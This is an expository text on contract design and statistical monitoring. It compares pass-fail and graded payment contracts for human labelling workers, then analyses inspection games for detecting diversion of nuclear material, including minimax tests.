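The stopping condition compares the chosen effort only with efforts close to it, but the worker can also do nothing, fail, and keep the base pay. In the example with 100 observations, giving up is the worse choice because it yields practically zero, while an effort of 1 yields an expected gain of 1.46. With a bonus of 0.4, the formula still gives a mark, 0.903, at which the marginal incentive equals the marginal cost when θ = 1. However, a worker who put in that effort would pass 83% of the time and earn an average bonus of 0.33, which is less than the effort's cost of 0.50, so they would do better to give up.

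Holmstrom's formula also checks only small deviations, a method economists call the first-order approach. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) shows that this approach is valid more often than the earlier literature suggested. If the agent is at least moderately risk-averse and the data meet certain conditions, it gives the right contract whenever the agent's outside option is good enough. In the paper's main example, where output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, the approach fails when the outside option is worth −$1,000 but works at every positive value they plot.

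The failures occur because a monitor offers a harsh contract to an agent with poor alternatives. The contract pays nothing until output is close to the intended level, so the agent may prefer not to try. An agent with better alternatives must be paid more, and the best contract starts paying at lower output.

This reassurance doesn't extend to a pass-fail contract. Azevedo and Wolff let the monitor choose the whole shape of the payment, whereas a pass-fail contract pays no bonus below the cutoff. Raising the base pay doesn't help if the bonus W stays the same, because a worker who gives up receives the base pay too. The company has to compare working with giving up directly, and check that the bonus times the increase in the chance of passing covers the full cost of effort.

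In the example with 100 observations, the smallest bonus that meets this condition is about 0.56. The false failure rate is about 10% with this bonus, compared with 2.1% with the bonus of 2, but the worker bears less risk because much less is at stake. The variance of utility from pay is about 0.03 with the small bonus and 0.08 with the large one, so a worker with square-root utility would need less than half as much extra pay to compensate for the risk. The variance of the verdict is therefore a poor guide to the worker's risk when the bonus can change. Still, a company would be unwise to set the bonus as low as 0.56, because any worker whose costs are slightly above the company's estimate would stop trying.

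The option to give up also explains why pass-fail contracts improve so slowly. If workers could make only small changes in effort, the company could put the mark at the target and cut the bonus to about 2.5/√n. Half the workers would fail, but the bonus would be so small that the variance of utility would be only about 1.6/n. But workers can also give up entirely, and they would, because such a small bonus wouldn't compensate them for the whole effort. In their proof for golden questions, Liu and colleagues use this fact to show that the bonus must be at least the difference in disutility between the intended effort and none.

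The limits on pay stop the company from using the opposite extreme, Mirrlees's rare and severe penalty, which here would mean a bonus of about 750 and a pass mark of 0.6. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) rules out such "shoot the agent" contracts by setting a lower limit on wages.

### Beyond normal noise

For other distributions, the proof relies on the central limit theorem: when n is large, the total score divided by its standard deviation is close to normal. A Berry-Esseen bound limits how far from normal it can be at a given n. Liu and colleagues use a version that is tighter in the tails. At z standard deviations from the mean, the distribution function of the standardized score differs from the normal one by at most a constant times 1/(√n(1 + |z|³)).

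This is precise enough for the false failure rate. The mark lies about √(log n) standard deviations below the worker's effort, so the error is at most of order 1/(√n(log n)^1.5), which is smaller than the failure rate by a factor of log n.

The step for the incentive is weaker as written. The proof shows that the average of the scaled score over the passing results differs from its value under the normal approximation by at most the order of 1/√n. The incentive formula multiplies this average by √n, which leaves an error of up to constant size. The worker stops where the incentive equals E′(θ), which is also of constant size, so the error could be as large as E′(θ) itself.

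The same bound can close this gap if it is applied to the failing results. The score averages zero, so its total over the passing results is the negative of its total over the failing ones. The failing results all lie in the far tail, where the bound is much tighter. This reduces the error in the incentive to the order of 1/log n, which goes to zero as data accumulate.

The golden questions don't quite fit the theorem's assumptions, although Liu and colleagues write that all their examples do. A right answer has probability (1 + η)/2, so the exponential-family form holds for the log-odds of a right answer, log((1 + η)/(1 − η)), and not for η. An effort cost that curves upwards in η may not curve upwards in the log-odds.

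This matters little for the conclusion, because *How Humans Help LLMs* proves the same rate for right and wrong answers without the normal approximation. Liu and colleagues first show that, at the worker's chosen effort, the probability of getting exactly k right answers is of order 1/n. Below k, each count is less likely than the one above it by a fraction of about √(log n / n). Summing these probabilities as a geometric series gives a failure rate of order 1/√(n log n).

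The proof also shows that the shortfall is of order 1/√(I·n log n), where I is the Fisher information of one observation. Doubling the information in each golden question therefore helps about as much as asking twice as many questions.

### Setting and updating the mark

These results give a rule for placing the mark below the target:

τ = θ* − √( log( nI·W² / (2πE′(θ*)²) ) / (nI) )

The rule works only if there is enough data for the logarithm to be positive. Otherwise, even the peak of the bell curve lies below the marginal cost. After computing the mark, the company should check that the worker wouldn't rather give up. It should also recompute the mark whenever it changes the number of observations, their quality or the bonus.

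In the earlier $20 bonus example, the labelling worker's intended care is η = 0.8, or 90% right answers, and the worker values uncertain pay at its average. Near the intended level, one more percentage point of care costs the worker 30 cents. With 100 questions, the formula gives a pass mark of 85 right answers. An exact binomial calculation shows that, at this mark, one more point of care raises the expected bonus by 31 cents, which nearly matches its cost, so the worker chooses a level very near 0.8. About 4% of workers who take the intended care fail.

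With 1,000 questions, the mark should be 878 right answers (87.8%), and false failures drop to about 1%. If the company kept the old mark of 85%, care would fall to about 0.75.

The company doesn't need to know the worker's costs very accurately, since they enter the formula only through a logarithm. In the normal example with 100 observations and a mark of 0.796, a worker whose effort costs twice what the company believes chooses an effort of 0.96 instead of 1. Errors in the mark matter more, because effort changes almost one for one with the mark. A mark 0.17 too high raises effort by about 0.17, as long as the bonus is large enough to keep the worker from giving up.

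With a small bonus, even that mistake can do serious harm. At a bonus of 0.6, the right mark for 100 observations is 0.868, and the worker puts in an effort of 1. If the company raised the mark to 1 in the hope of better work, the worker would give up. A company unsure how burdensome its workers find effort has reason to pay somewhat more than the minimum bonus and to keep the mark clearly below the target.

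### How general the result is

The claim that the rate can't be improved applies only to pass-fail contracts. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that assigning an amount to each answer and paying the average shrinks the shortfall faster, at a rate of 1/n. The slow rate also depends on the agent being able to choose any level of effort. Frick and colleagues find that a pass-fail contract shrinks the shortfall exponentially fast when the agent picks from a finite list of actions.

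The lower bound comes from the golden-question case in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The proof there covers every rule that assigns each number of right answers its own probability of a bonus, including rules that pay for 85 right answers but not for 86. It shows that the rule with the least variance never pays below some number, always pays above it, and may pay at random at exactly that number. So a pass mark is the best pass-fail rule for such data, and the calculation for pass marks gives the rate. This one example shows that no better rate holds for all the distributions the theorem covers, though a better rate may hold for some of them.

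The treatment of effort with several components is less convincing. Liu and colleagues allow θ to be a vector, then reduce the proof to one dimension by looking along a straight line through θ*, which they say loses no generality. This argument can establish a pass mark for each line, but the worker may move in any direction, and the company needs one test that works against all of them. Suppose a worker can put effort into checking facts or into spotting harmful content, and the test adds up the evidence on both. The worker can then do less of whichever is harder and make up for it with the other, without changing the chance of passing. With independent normal noise of equal size, the company could prevent this by weighting the two in proportion to their marginal costs at the target, but it would need to know how those costs compare, which it can't learn from the proof along a single line.

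## Should the result be pass or fail, or a graded payment?

A company that tests a worker with a hundred golden questions can attach an amount to each answer and pay the average, instead of passing or failing the worker. Under this linear contract, a worker with 91 right answers earns slightly more than one with 90. Both linear and pass-fail contracts can make the intended level of care the worker's best choice, but both also make pay depend partly on luck. A risk-averse worker demands higher pay to bear that risk, so the company should prefer whichever contract gives the same incentive with less risk.

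### What luck costs

The participation condition fixes the worker's average utility from pay. Write v for that utility and h(v) for the money that produces it. A risk-averse worker needs more money for each further unit of utility than for the last one, so h curves upwards. When v varies, the average of h(v) is therefore higher than h at the average v. Mathematicians call the difference a Jensen gap. Here it is the extra money the monitor pays because results depend partly on luck, and economists call it the **risk premium**. For small variations, a Taylor expansion gives

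risk premium ≈ ½ · r · Var(w)

where Var(w) is the variance of pay. The worker's absolute risk aversion, r = −u″/u′, is the percentage rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as pay rises. A worker with r = 0.01 per dollar would give up about 50 cents to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $10, because the variance of that gamble is 100.

If a contract induces the first-best effort and leaves the worker just willing to accept, the only loss relative to the first best is the risk premium. Frick and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues in *How Humans Help LLMs*, both start their proofs from this fact, so they can find the cheapest contract by finding the one with the least variance.

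A risk-neutral worker has r = 0, so the premium is zero. Suppose care costs the worker $18.75 × η², which is $12 at the intended η = 0.8, and the worker could earn $12 elsewhere. The company asks a single golden question, pays $30 for a right answer and charges the worker $30 for a wrong one. One more percentage point of care raises the chance of a right answer by half a point, which raises the worker's expected pay by 30 cents. At η = 0.8 it also costs the worker 30 cents, so the worker chooses 0.8. Average pay is $24, the same as in the first-best, so ninety-nine more questions would save the company nothing. This is an example of the contract Liu and colleagues derive for the risk-neutral case.

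The example also assumes that the company can set any payment, including a fine. Without fines, it would have to pay $60 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which raises the average bill to $54. Asking more questions then lowers the bill, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. With a hundred questions, the company can pay 60 cents per right answer, minus $30 from the total. Pay falls below zero only if the worker gets fewer than 50 right, which practically never happens to a careful worker.

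If the worker has a risk aversion of 0.01 and care stays at 0.8, a single question gives pay a variance of 324, and the formula gives a premium of $1.62. The exact premium under constant risk aversion is $1.90, since the formula works best for small gambles. With a hundred questions, the variance falls to 3.24 and the premium to less than two cents.

### With a few options, pass-fail is better

Frick and colleagues study a risk-averse agent who picks from a finite list of actions. The monitor sees n independent observations, knows which action it wants and can choose any payment rule above a wage floor. Under the best rule, the monitor's shortfall from what it would get if it could observe the action directly shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the smallest KL divergence per observation between an action that takes less effort and the intended one. A pass-fail contract achieves the same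 exponential rate. A more elaborate contract may be cheaper for a given n, but the advantage is small, because for any fraction ε, a pass-fail contract with (1 + ε)n observations does better than the best contract of any shape with n observations once n is large enough.

KL divergence depends on which of the two behaviours generates the data, because it averages the log-likelihood ratio over that data. Here the data come from the lower-effort behaviour. Suppose the company wants 90% right answers and the worker could also deliver 80% or guess. The divergence is 0.51 for guessing and 0.044 for 80% accuracy. If the data came from the 90% behaviour instead, the values would be 0.37 and 0.037. The smaller value, 0.044, determines the rate, so the shortfall falls tenfold with about every 52 extra questions. If guessing were the only alternative, five extra questions would be enough for the same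 reduction.

The direction of the divergence follows from where the best pass mark lies. False failures make a careful worker's pay uncertain, and the company has to compensate for this. False passes only weaken the incentive, which a somewhat larger bonus can offset. The company should therefore set the mark as low as it can without making careless work attractive, just above the result that careless work typically produces. A careful worker then fails only if their data look like a careless worker's typical data, and the chance of this shrinks at the rate given by the divergence from the careless worker's distribution to the careful one's.

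With a hundred questions and the three levels of care used earlier, which cost $12, $6 and nothing, two possible marks compare as follows.

| Pass mark | 90% worker fails | 80% worker passes | Bonus | Variance of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 7.3% | 8.0% | $13.00 | 11.4 |
| 82 | 0.5% | 36% | $12.50 | 0.7 |

A statistician who minds both errors equally would choose a mark of 86. But the 36% applies only to workers who choose something other than 90%, and no worker has reason to, because 90% is the worker's best choice at either mark. The lower mark reduces the variance by a factor of about 16. Frick and colleagues see a parallel in practice, citing Joseph and Kalwani's 1998 observation that organizations tend to give bonuses for acceptable performance, not only exceptional performance.

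Linear contracts do much worse in this setting. Their shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/n, because pay changes with every small fluctuation in the average. The company can't avoid this by flattening the payment, since the intended action must earn enough more on average than an easier one to make up for the extra effort. A pass-fail contract pays the same amount for every ordinary result and changes the payment only for rare ones.

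Frick and colleagues illustrate the gap with normal data. The agent either works or doesn't, each observation has a mean of 1 or 0 accordingly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Working costs 0.8 units of utility, and the agent's utility from a wage w is 1 − e^(−0.1w). In the first-best, the monitor pays 16.1. The best linear contract costs 12.95/n more than that, which is exactly half the agent's risk aversion of 0.1 times the variance of pay. Frick and colleagues plot its cost against two pass-fail contracts, one with a lenient mark of 0.1 and one with a mark of 0.5, halfway between the two means. Working out the extra cost of each contract from their model gives these figures:

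| Observations | Pass-fail, mark 0.1 | Pass-fail, mark 0.5 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 8.62 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The linear contract is slightly cheaper than the lenient pass-fail contract with three observations, but not with four or more. With the stricter mark, pass-fail needs more observations to become cheaper than the linear contract, so a company that chose pass-fail and set the mark halfway would lose much of the benefit at these sample sizes.

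Frick and colleagues extend the result from independent observations of a single choice to correlated data and to agents who occasionally adjust their action. They also consider a wage floor high enough that the agent earns more than the outside option. Pass-fail contracts still reach the best exponential rate in that case, but the rate is slower because the monitor must limit this surplus as well as the agent's risk.

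### With continuous effort, the graded payment is better

Frick and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can choose any level of effort. Liu and colleagues answer this in *How Humans Help LLMs* for answers marked right or wrong. The ranking reverses, and the best linear contract does better than the best pass-fail one. With n questions that each carry Fisher information I, the shortfall is of order 1/(I·n) for the best linear contract and 1/√(I·n·log n) for the best pass-fail contract. No contract improves on the order 1/(I·n).

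The limit follows from the covariance inequality used earlier to show how much the agent's utility from pay must vary. The score from n observations has variance nI, so the variance of utility from pay is at least E′²/(nI), whatever the contract's shape. Statisticians use the same inequality to prove the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimator.

The proof in *How Humans Help LLMs* applies the inequality to money and assumes that expected pay rises with effort at the same rate as the first-best wage. The worker's choice guarantees this kind of equality only for utility. Applying the inequality to utility first and then converting to money gives the same rate without this assumption.

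A contract reaches the limit when the worker's utility from pay is linear in the score. For the earlier square-root worker, for example, Holmstrom's formula made the square root of pay linear in the score, and the company paid $16 plus $1/n. For golden questions and for normal noise, the score is itself linear in the average result, which is why paying per answer works so well. A payment whose dollar amount is linear in the score isn't quite as good, and Liu and colleagues claim only that it shrinks the shortfall at the best possible rate.

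More informative questions also help a linear contract more than a pass-fail one. Doubling I halves the linear contract's shortfall but reduces the pass-fail contract's by only about 29%. Liu and colleagues checked the rates in simulations, where n times the linear contract's shortfall settled at a constant. The linear contract also approached the first-best faster when they modelled workers labelling four public preference datasets.

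### Separated actions and near neighbours

The two theorems are consistent once we account for the distance between actions. A worker who lowers care by a small amount δ produces data whose divergence from the intended data is about Iδ²/2 per question. If the worker can choose any δ, the smallest divergence in Frick and colleagues' formula is zero, and so is the exponential rate. The formula then no longer gives the speed at which the shortfall shrinks, but Liu and colleagues' theorem does.

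A finite list of actions doesn't help much if the actions are close together. Suppose care can change only in steps of 0.01, and the company wants η = 0.8. The closest less careful action gives 89.5% right answers, and the divergence from 90% is 0.00014. The exponential theorem still applies, but the company would need about 17,000 extra questions for each tenfold reduction. With a hundred questions, only steps of about 0.2 in η are well separated. Actions are well separated when n, the number of questions, times the divergence of the nearest less careful action is well above one. This condition may easily hold for an agent who either carries out an inspection or skips it, but it won't for a labeller who can read each response a little faster.

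Liu and colleagues also consider a worker who must choose an effort level from a grid with steps of size r. A pass-fail contract would approach the best outcome on the grid exponentially fast, with an error of about e^(−r²n), omitting the constant in the exponent. But the ideal effort might lie between two grid points. Because the company's profit is flat near its peak, missing the ideal by up to r/2 lowers profit by an amount of order r². A finer grid reduces this loss but increases the first error. The best compromise sets r² at about log n / n, which makes the total loss also of order log n / n.

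Leaving out constants, this gives 0.0009 for n = 10,000, compared with 0.0033 for pass-fail contracts with continuous effort and 0.0001 for linear ones. The grid therefore seems to recover most of the performance lost under the pass-fail contract, but only because the worker can't choose effort levels between its points. Listing approved effort levels in a contract doesn't stop the worker from choosing others, so Liu and colleagues treat the grid as a benchmark.

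### Why the bonus can't shrink with the data

A bonus that shrank in proportion to 1/√n would deter small cuts in effort, but workers would give up altogether. In the normal example, effort θ lowers the worker's utility by θ²/2 and the company wants θ = 1. With 100 observations and a pass mark of 1, this bonus would be 0.25 in units of the worker's utility. The variance of pay would stay only 57% above the theoretical minimum for any amount of data, so a pass-fail contract would also reach the best rate if workers could not give up.

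The area under the bell-shaped incentive curve equals the bonus, which must cover the whole cost of going from no effort to the intended level. Because the area can't shrink, the peak must rise far above the marginal cost as the curve narrows. The worker then stops increasing effort on the curve's right-hand slope, and the failures in that tail produce the slow rate.

The proof of the pass-fail theorem depends on this argument but introduces it late. The second part of the proof minimizes the variance of the pass-fail rule, subject only to the condition that the worker gains nothing from a small change in effort. With that condition alone, the best rule would have a pass mark in the middle of the results and a bonus that shrinks as n grows. Its variance would be of order 1/n, which would contradict the theorem. The last step of that part excludes this rule with a lemma that implicitly holds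 the bonus steady as n grows.

The justification is the minimum bonus mentioned earlier, which appears only in the third part, where Liu and colleagues establish the role of Fisher information. The theorem holds with that minimum in place. For a fixed bonus, a pass mark is still the best rule, because failing the lowest scores first gives the required incentive with the fewest false failures.

A company might try paying one bonus to stop workers giving up and another to fine-tune their effort. Suppose it pays 0.6 for reaching an easy mark of 0.5, which a worker at θ = 1 misses less than once in a million times, and adds the small bonus of 0.25 at a mark of 1. The worker no longer gives up, but chooses an effort of about 0.66, passes the easy mark 95% of the time and ignores the other bonus. To prevent this, the company would have to add a bonus between the two marks, then others in the remaining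 gaps, until there were enough steps to amount to a graded payment.

The linear contract avoids the problem because its incentive is the same at every level of effort. In the example, it pays the average observation plus a constant, so each unit of effort adds one unit of pay. Going from no effort to θ = 1 adds 1 to pay and costs 0.5. In general, if the marginal cost of effort rises with effort, a linear payment rate that covers the marginal cost at the intended level exceeds it at every lower level.

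These are the variances of utility from pay in the normal example, with each contract set to induce θ = 1:

| Observations | Pass-fail, bonus of 2 | Pass-fail, smallest bonus that works | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

With 100 observations, the linear contract has about an eighth of the variance of the pass-fail contract with a bonus of 2. With 10,000 observations, it has about a sixtieth, but neither worker then bears much risk.

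### When the company misjudges the worker

So far, we have assumed that the company knows exactly how burdensome its workers find effort. Suppose instead that it believes effort costs θ²/2, but the true cost is half that. Under the linear contract, the worker keeps adding effort until its marginal cost, now θ/2, reaches 1 at θ = 2, twice the effort the company intended. Under the pass-fail contract with 100 observations, a mark of 0.796 and a bonus of 2, effort rises only to 1.03, because the incentive drops steeply once the worker is safely past the mark.

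Whether the extra effort hurts the company depends on what that effort is worth. Suppose the company gains one unit of value for each unit of effort up to 1 and nothing beyond that, and it set the base pay so that total pay would just compensate the worker it expected for an effort of 1. Ignoring risk, it expected to pay 0.5 for work worth 1. The linear contract now costs it 1.5 for the same value, so it loses 0.5. The pass-fail contract costs 0.52 and leaves a profit of 0.48.

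If the value keeps rising by one for each unit of effort, an effort of 2 maximizes the joint gain of the company and a worker with such low costs. That gain is 1 under the linear contract, compared with 0.77 under pass-fail. But the company makes about 0.5 under either contract, because the linear contract pays the worker the full value of every extra unit of effort.

These amounts are large compared with the savings on risk. Even for a worker with a risk aversion of 1 per unit of pay, the premium with 100 observations is about 0.04 under the pass-fail contract and 0.005 under the linear one. A company that wants a fixed standard and doesn't know its workers' costs well may reasonably accept the pass-fail contract's higher premium. This reasoning applies to the large bonus of 2, but with the smallest workable bonus, a worker whose costs are slightly higher than expected gives up.

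Under a linear contract, small changes in the pay rate can also cause large changes in effort when the marginal cost of effort hardly changes with effort. Liu and colleagues allow for this case, since they assume only that marginal cost never falls. If marginal cost were constant, a risk-neutral worker paid exactly that rate would be indifferent between all levels of effort, and a slightly higher or lower rate would push them to maximum or minimum effort. The doubling in the example comes from the quadratic cost, and a more sharply rising cost would produce a smaller response.

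The linear contract works better when the company misjudges the noise, because its rate of pay doesn't depend on the number of observations or how noisy they are. If each observation has twice the standard deviation the company assumed, the worker under the linear contract still chooses 1, while the worker under the pass-fail contract goes up to about 1.12 to keep a safe margin above the pass mark.

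### A graded payment with a ceiling

A company that wants a fixed standard can get most of both advantages by grading the payment only up to that standard. In the normal example, the company could pay two units for each unit of the average result, up to a result of 1. A worker at θ = 1 gets a result below 1 half the time, so extra effort earns two units half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average return is therefore 1, which equals its marginal cost.

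The incentive is close to 2 at low effort and falls steadily as effort rises, so the worker has one best effort level and no reason to give up. The variance of utility from pay is 1.36/n, compared with 1/n for the linear contract, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best possible rate.

| With 100 observations | Pass-fail, bonus of 2 | Graded with a ceiling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of utility from pay | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
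| Effort if it costs half as much as believed | 1.03 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Effort if it costs what the company believes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effort if it costs twice as much as believed | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The last row applies only if the worker has already accepted the contract. A worker who knew beforehand that effort would cost twice as much might demand higher base pay under any of the three contracts.

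The ceiling limits how much the company can overpay and makes the contract less sensitive to errors in estimating the noise. Because the ceiling is set exactly at the intended effort, a worker who makes that effort scores below it half the time whatever the standard deviation, and so still chooses θ = 1 if the noise doubles. But the ceiling gives workers who could easily do much better almost no reason to do so.

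For a risk-neutral labelling worker with the quadratic cost used earlier, a linear contract on a hundred golden questions pays 60 cents per right answer. If pay stopped rising at 90 right answers, the company would need to pay about $1.12 for each one up to that point and adjust the base pay to match. The rate is higher because, at η = 0.8, an extra right answer raises the worker's pay only about 54% of the time.

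## Which statistic is safest when the agent can choose where to deviate?

If a labelling worker can only vary how much care they take, a pass mark on one estimate can control their deviation. Other agents can also choose where to deviate. A nuclear plant operator who wants to divert plutonium, for example, can take it all in January or a little every month, and a statistic that easily catches one of these may miss the other. Game theorists have worked on such problems since the first analyses of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work and treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

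### A balance for each period

Here the inspector is the monitor and the plant operator is the agent. A false failure, which inspectors call a false alarm, occurs when the test raises an alarm although the operator is honest.

Suppose the plant starts a period with inventory I₀, has a net inflow of D₁, and ends with inventory I₁. The material balance is X₁ = I₀ + D₁ − I₁, the amount that should be there minus the amount that is. With exact measurements, X₁ would equal the loss. Measurement errors make it vary around the loss, with a roughly normal distribution.

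Neighbouring balances share an inventory. For example, I₁ is the closing inventory of the first period and the opening inventory of the second. A measurement error that makes I₁ too high makes X₁ too low and X₂ too high by the same amount, so the two balances are negatively correlated. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variances of all the balances and the covariances between them.

In a two-period example, the flows are measured exactly and the error in each inventory has a variance of 0.5. Each balance then has a variance of one, and the two balances have a correlation of −0.5. The operator wants to divert a total of M = 2 units, and the inspector accepts a 5% false alarm rate, so the critical value z is 1.645 standard deviations.

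### If the inspector knew the pattern

Let the vector m list the loss in each period. For a known m, the Neyman-Pearson lemma says that the best test uses the likelihood ratio between this loss and no loss. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, works this out for normal errors. The logarithm of the ratio is mᵀΣ⁻¹X − ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m, and only the first term depends on the data, so the inspector should raise an alarm when mᵀΣ⁻¹X is large. This statistic has a variance of mᵀΣ⁻¹m. Its mean is zero without a loss and mᵀΣ⁻¹m with one, which gives

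probability of detection = Φ(√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) − z)

If the inspector expects the whole loss in period 1, the best statistic is proportional to X₁ + ½X₂. Although nothing is missing from the second balance, it gets some weight because it helps cancel the error in the shared inventory. The test detects the expected loss with probability Φ(2.31 − 1.645), or about 0.75. Using X₁ alone would give 0.64.

An operator who knows this statistic takes the material in period 2 instead. Then X₁ + ½X₂ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.87, so the probability of detection falls to Φ(1.15 − 1.645), or about 0.31.

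### The pattern that is hardest to detect

Now suppose the inspector could always use the best test for whatever pattern the operator chose. The operator would pick the m that minimises mᵀΣ⁻¹m while its parts still add up to M. Write 1 for the vector of ones, so the constraint is 1ᵀm = M. Lagrange's method gives 2Σ⁻¹m = λ1, which means that m is proportional to Σ1. Scaling it to the right total gives

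m* = M · Σ1 / (1ᵀΣ1)

The inspector's best statistic against m* is m*ᵀΣ⁻¹X. The matrices Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, leaving a multiple of 1ᵀX, the plain sum of the balances. Its variance is 1ᵀΣ1, so it detects the loss with probability

Φ( M/√(1ᵀΣ1) − z )

In the example, m* takes one unit in each period. The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and detects the loss with probability Φ(2 − 1.645), or about 0.64. This probability is the same for every other split, because the sum's mean depends only on the total.

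This proves that neither side can do better. The sum gives the inspector a detection probability of at least 0.64 whatever the operator does, and no test with the same false alarm rate can exceed 0.64 if the operator uses m*. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point. The inspector can run the test without computing m* or knowing M, because the sum and its cutoff are the same for any total.

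The formula for m* also shows how the operator hides the diversion. If measurement errors alone summed to M, they would on average be spread over the periods in the same proportions as m*, so an operator who follows m* imitates measurement error. Once the inspector knows the sum, any given split between the periods is equally probable with and without the diversion, so by Holmstrom's informativeness principle the split gives the inspector no further information.

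The operator can follow the pattern m* only if it doesn't require a negative loss in any period. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) shows that with two periods and independent measurement errors, it never does, because the variance of each balance includes the variance of the shared inventory. If m* did require a negative loss, a weighted sum would give a better guarantee than the unweighted sum.

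### Ignoring eleven inventories

When the inspector adds up the balances, every intermediate inventory cancels, leaving the opening inventory plus all the flows minus the closing inventory. The intermediate inventory measurements therefore don't affect the sum, and leaving them out is wasteful against some losses.

Jaech worked out in 1977 which weights are best if the same amount disappears in every period. For twelve monthly balances, again with exact flows and the same inventory errors, his weights rise from 12 for January to 42 for June and July, then fall back to 12 for December. The weighted statistic detects a steady loss totaling 2 units with probability 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the sum. But if the operator takes everything in January or in December, the probability drops to 0.35, while the sum still gives 0.64.

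Avenhaus doubts that Jaech's statistic is useful against deliberate diversion, because an operator can choose a diversion pattern in response to its weights. It suits a plant manager looking for a leaking pipe, since a leak doesn't react to the weights. The choice of statistic therefore depends on who or what causes the loss. To keep detection power against an operator who adapts to the test, the inspector gives up power against the loss pattern that seemed likely.

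### From detection to deterrence

Avenhaus splits the problem into two steps to answer some critics' objection that a game-theoretic analysis requires both sides' payoffs, which nobody will ever know. With the false-alarm rate fixed, the inspector wants to maximise the probability of detection and a diverting operator wants to minimise it, so the best test and diversion pattern can be found without any other payoffs. Those payoffs matter only for choosing the false-alarm rate and for the operator's decision whether to divert.

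For that decision, *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) compares the operator's expected payoff from diverting with the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose detection costs the operator as much as an undetected diversion gains, and a false alarm costs half as much. An operator who knows the test then complies if the probability of detection is above one half plus a quarter of the false-alarm rate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this threshold is 0.51. The sum deters this operator, but the statistic designed for a loss in period 1 does not, because the operator can divert in a way that this statistic detects with a probability of only 0.31.

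The inspector could make diversion unprofitable with the statistic designed for period 1 by lowering its cutoff, but the false alarm rate would then be about 14%, compared with 2.4% for the sum.

### Least favourable alternatives

The same reasoning works when the data aren't normally distributed and the deviations aren't losses of material. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) describes a general version in which the attacker chooses the data's probability distribution from a given set. The defender may choose any decision rule, including a randomised one, whose false-alarm probability stays below a limit.

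The **least favourable alternative** is the deviation that gives the agent what it wants and is hardest to distinguish from compliance, even with the best test. It may be a random mixture of several deviations. A **minimax test** maximises the lowest detection probability across all the deviations that give the agent what it wants. To find one, the monitor can guess the least favourable alternative, construct the likelihood ratio test against it, and check whether any other deviation is less likely to be detected by that test. If none is, the test is minimax. Otherwise, the guess was wrong, because the agent would switch to the deviation that is less likely to be detected.

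Such a pair of strategies does not always exist. *On saddlepoints of two-person zero-sum games with application to data verification tests* (1998) gives sufficient conditions. Roughly, these are that one player's options form a closed and bounded set, the other player has a best response to every random mixture of them, and the payoff varies continuously.

The plain sum is right for the plant because a kilogram is worth the same to the operator in any period. If a unit taken in period i were worth cᵢ and the operator wanted a total value of M, the constraint would be cᵀm = M. The least favourable pattern would then be proportional to Σc, and the best statistic would be cᵀX. This statistic weights each balance by what a unit taken in that period is worth to the operator, regardless of how precisely the inspector can measure the balance.

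The labelling worker can skimp on checking facts or on spotting harmful content. The company should therefore weight the two tasks by their marginal costs, even if it measures one less precisely. Giving most weight to the less noisy estimate would encourage the worker to neglect the other task.

### When the monitor fits several parameters

A monitor that doesn't know the pattern might estimate it. With one unknown parameter, a cutoff on the MLE and a cutoff on the score amount to the same test. With several, the monitor must also choose a rejection region, the set of combinations of estimates that should raise an alarm.

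If the losses in the two periods can take any values, their maximum likelihood estimate is (X₁, X₂), and the maximum likelihood estimate of the total is X₁ + X₂, which is the safe statistic. A test based on it raises an alarm for all points (X₁, X₂) on one side of a straight line. For an inspector who assumes a pattern of losses, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, show that the most precise unbiased linear estimate of the total is a multiple of the Neyman-Pearson statistic for that pattern. For example, an inspector who assumes a loss in period 1 would estimate the total as X₁ + ½X₂. If the operator instead took two units in period 2, this estimate would average only one unit.

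Another common test compares the likelihood at the best-fitting losses with the likelihood at zero loss. If the fitted losses can have any sign, the inspector raises an alarm for every point outside an ellipse around zero. The test then also raises alarms for apparent gains of material, which use up part of the 5% allowance for false alarms. Requiring the fitted losses to be zero or more avoids this and gives a one-sided chi-squared test. Goldman, Whitty and colleagues (2009) found that the best rejection regions for a related set of nuclear inspection tests depend on one-sided chi-squared tests with more than one degree of freedom, and were surprised to find no details of the procedure in the literature.

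Avenhaus considers a version that searches over all patterns with the correct total M but allows negative losses in single periods. These are the detection probabilities in the two-period example, with 5% false alarms for every test:

| Alarm depends on | All in period 1 | All in period 2 | One unit in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Fitted losses of any sign | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
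| Fitted losses with the correct total | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Fitted losses of zero or more | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The sum X₁ + X₂ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three tests with fitted losses do worst when the operator splits the loss evenly. An uneven split counts as evidence of diversion in these tests, so some of their allowed false alarms come from splits that are uneven by chance, and this operator avoids uneven splits. Avenhaus also reports calculations by Shipley for two periods with independent measurement errors, in which ignoring the intermediate inventory worked better than a maximum likelihood ratio test.

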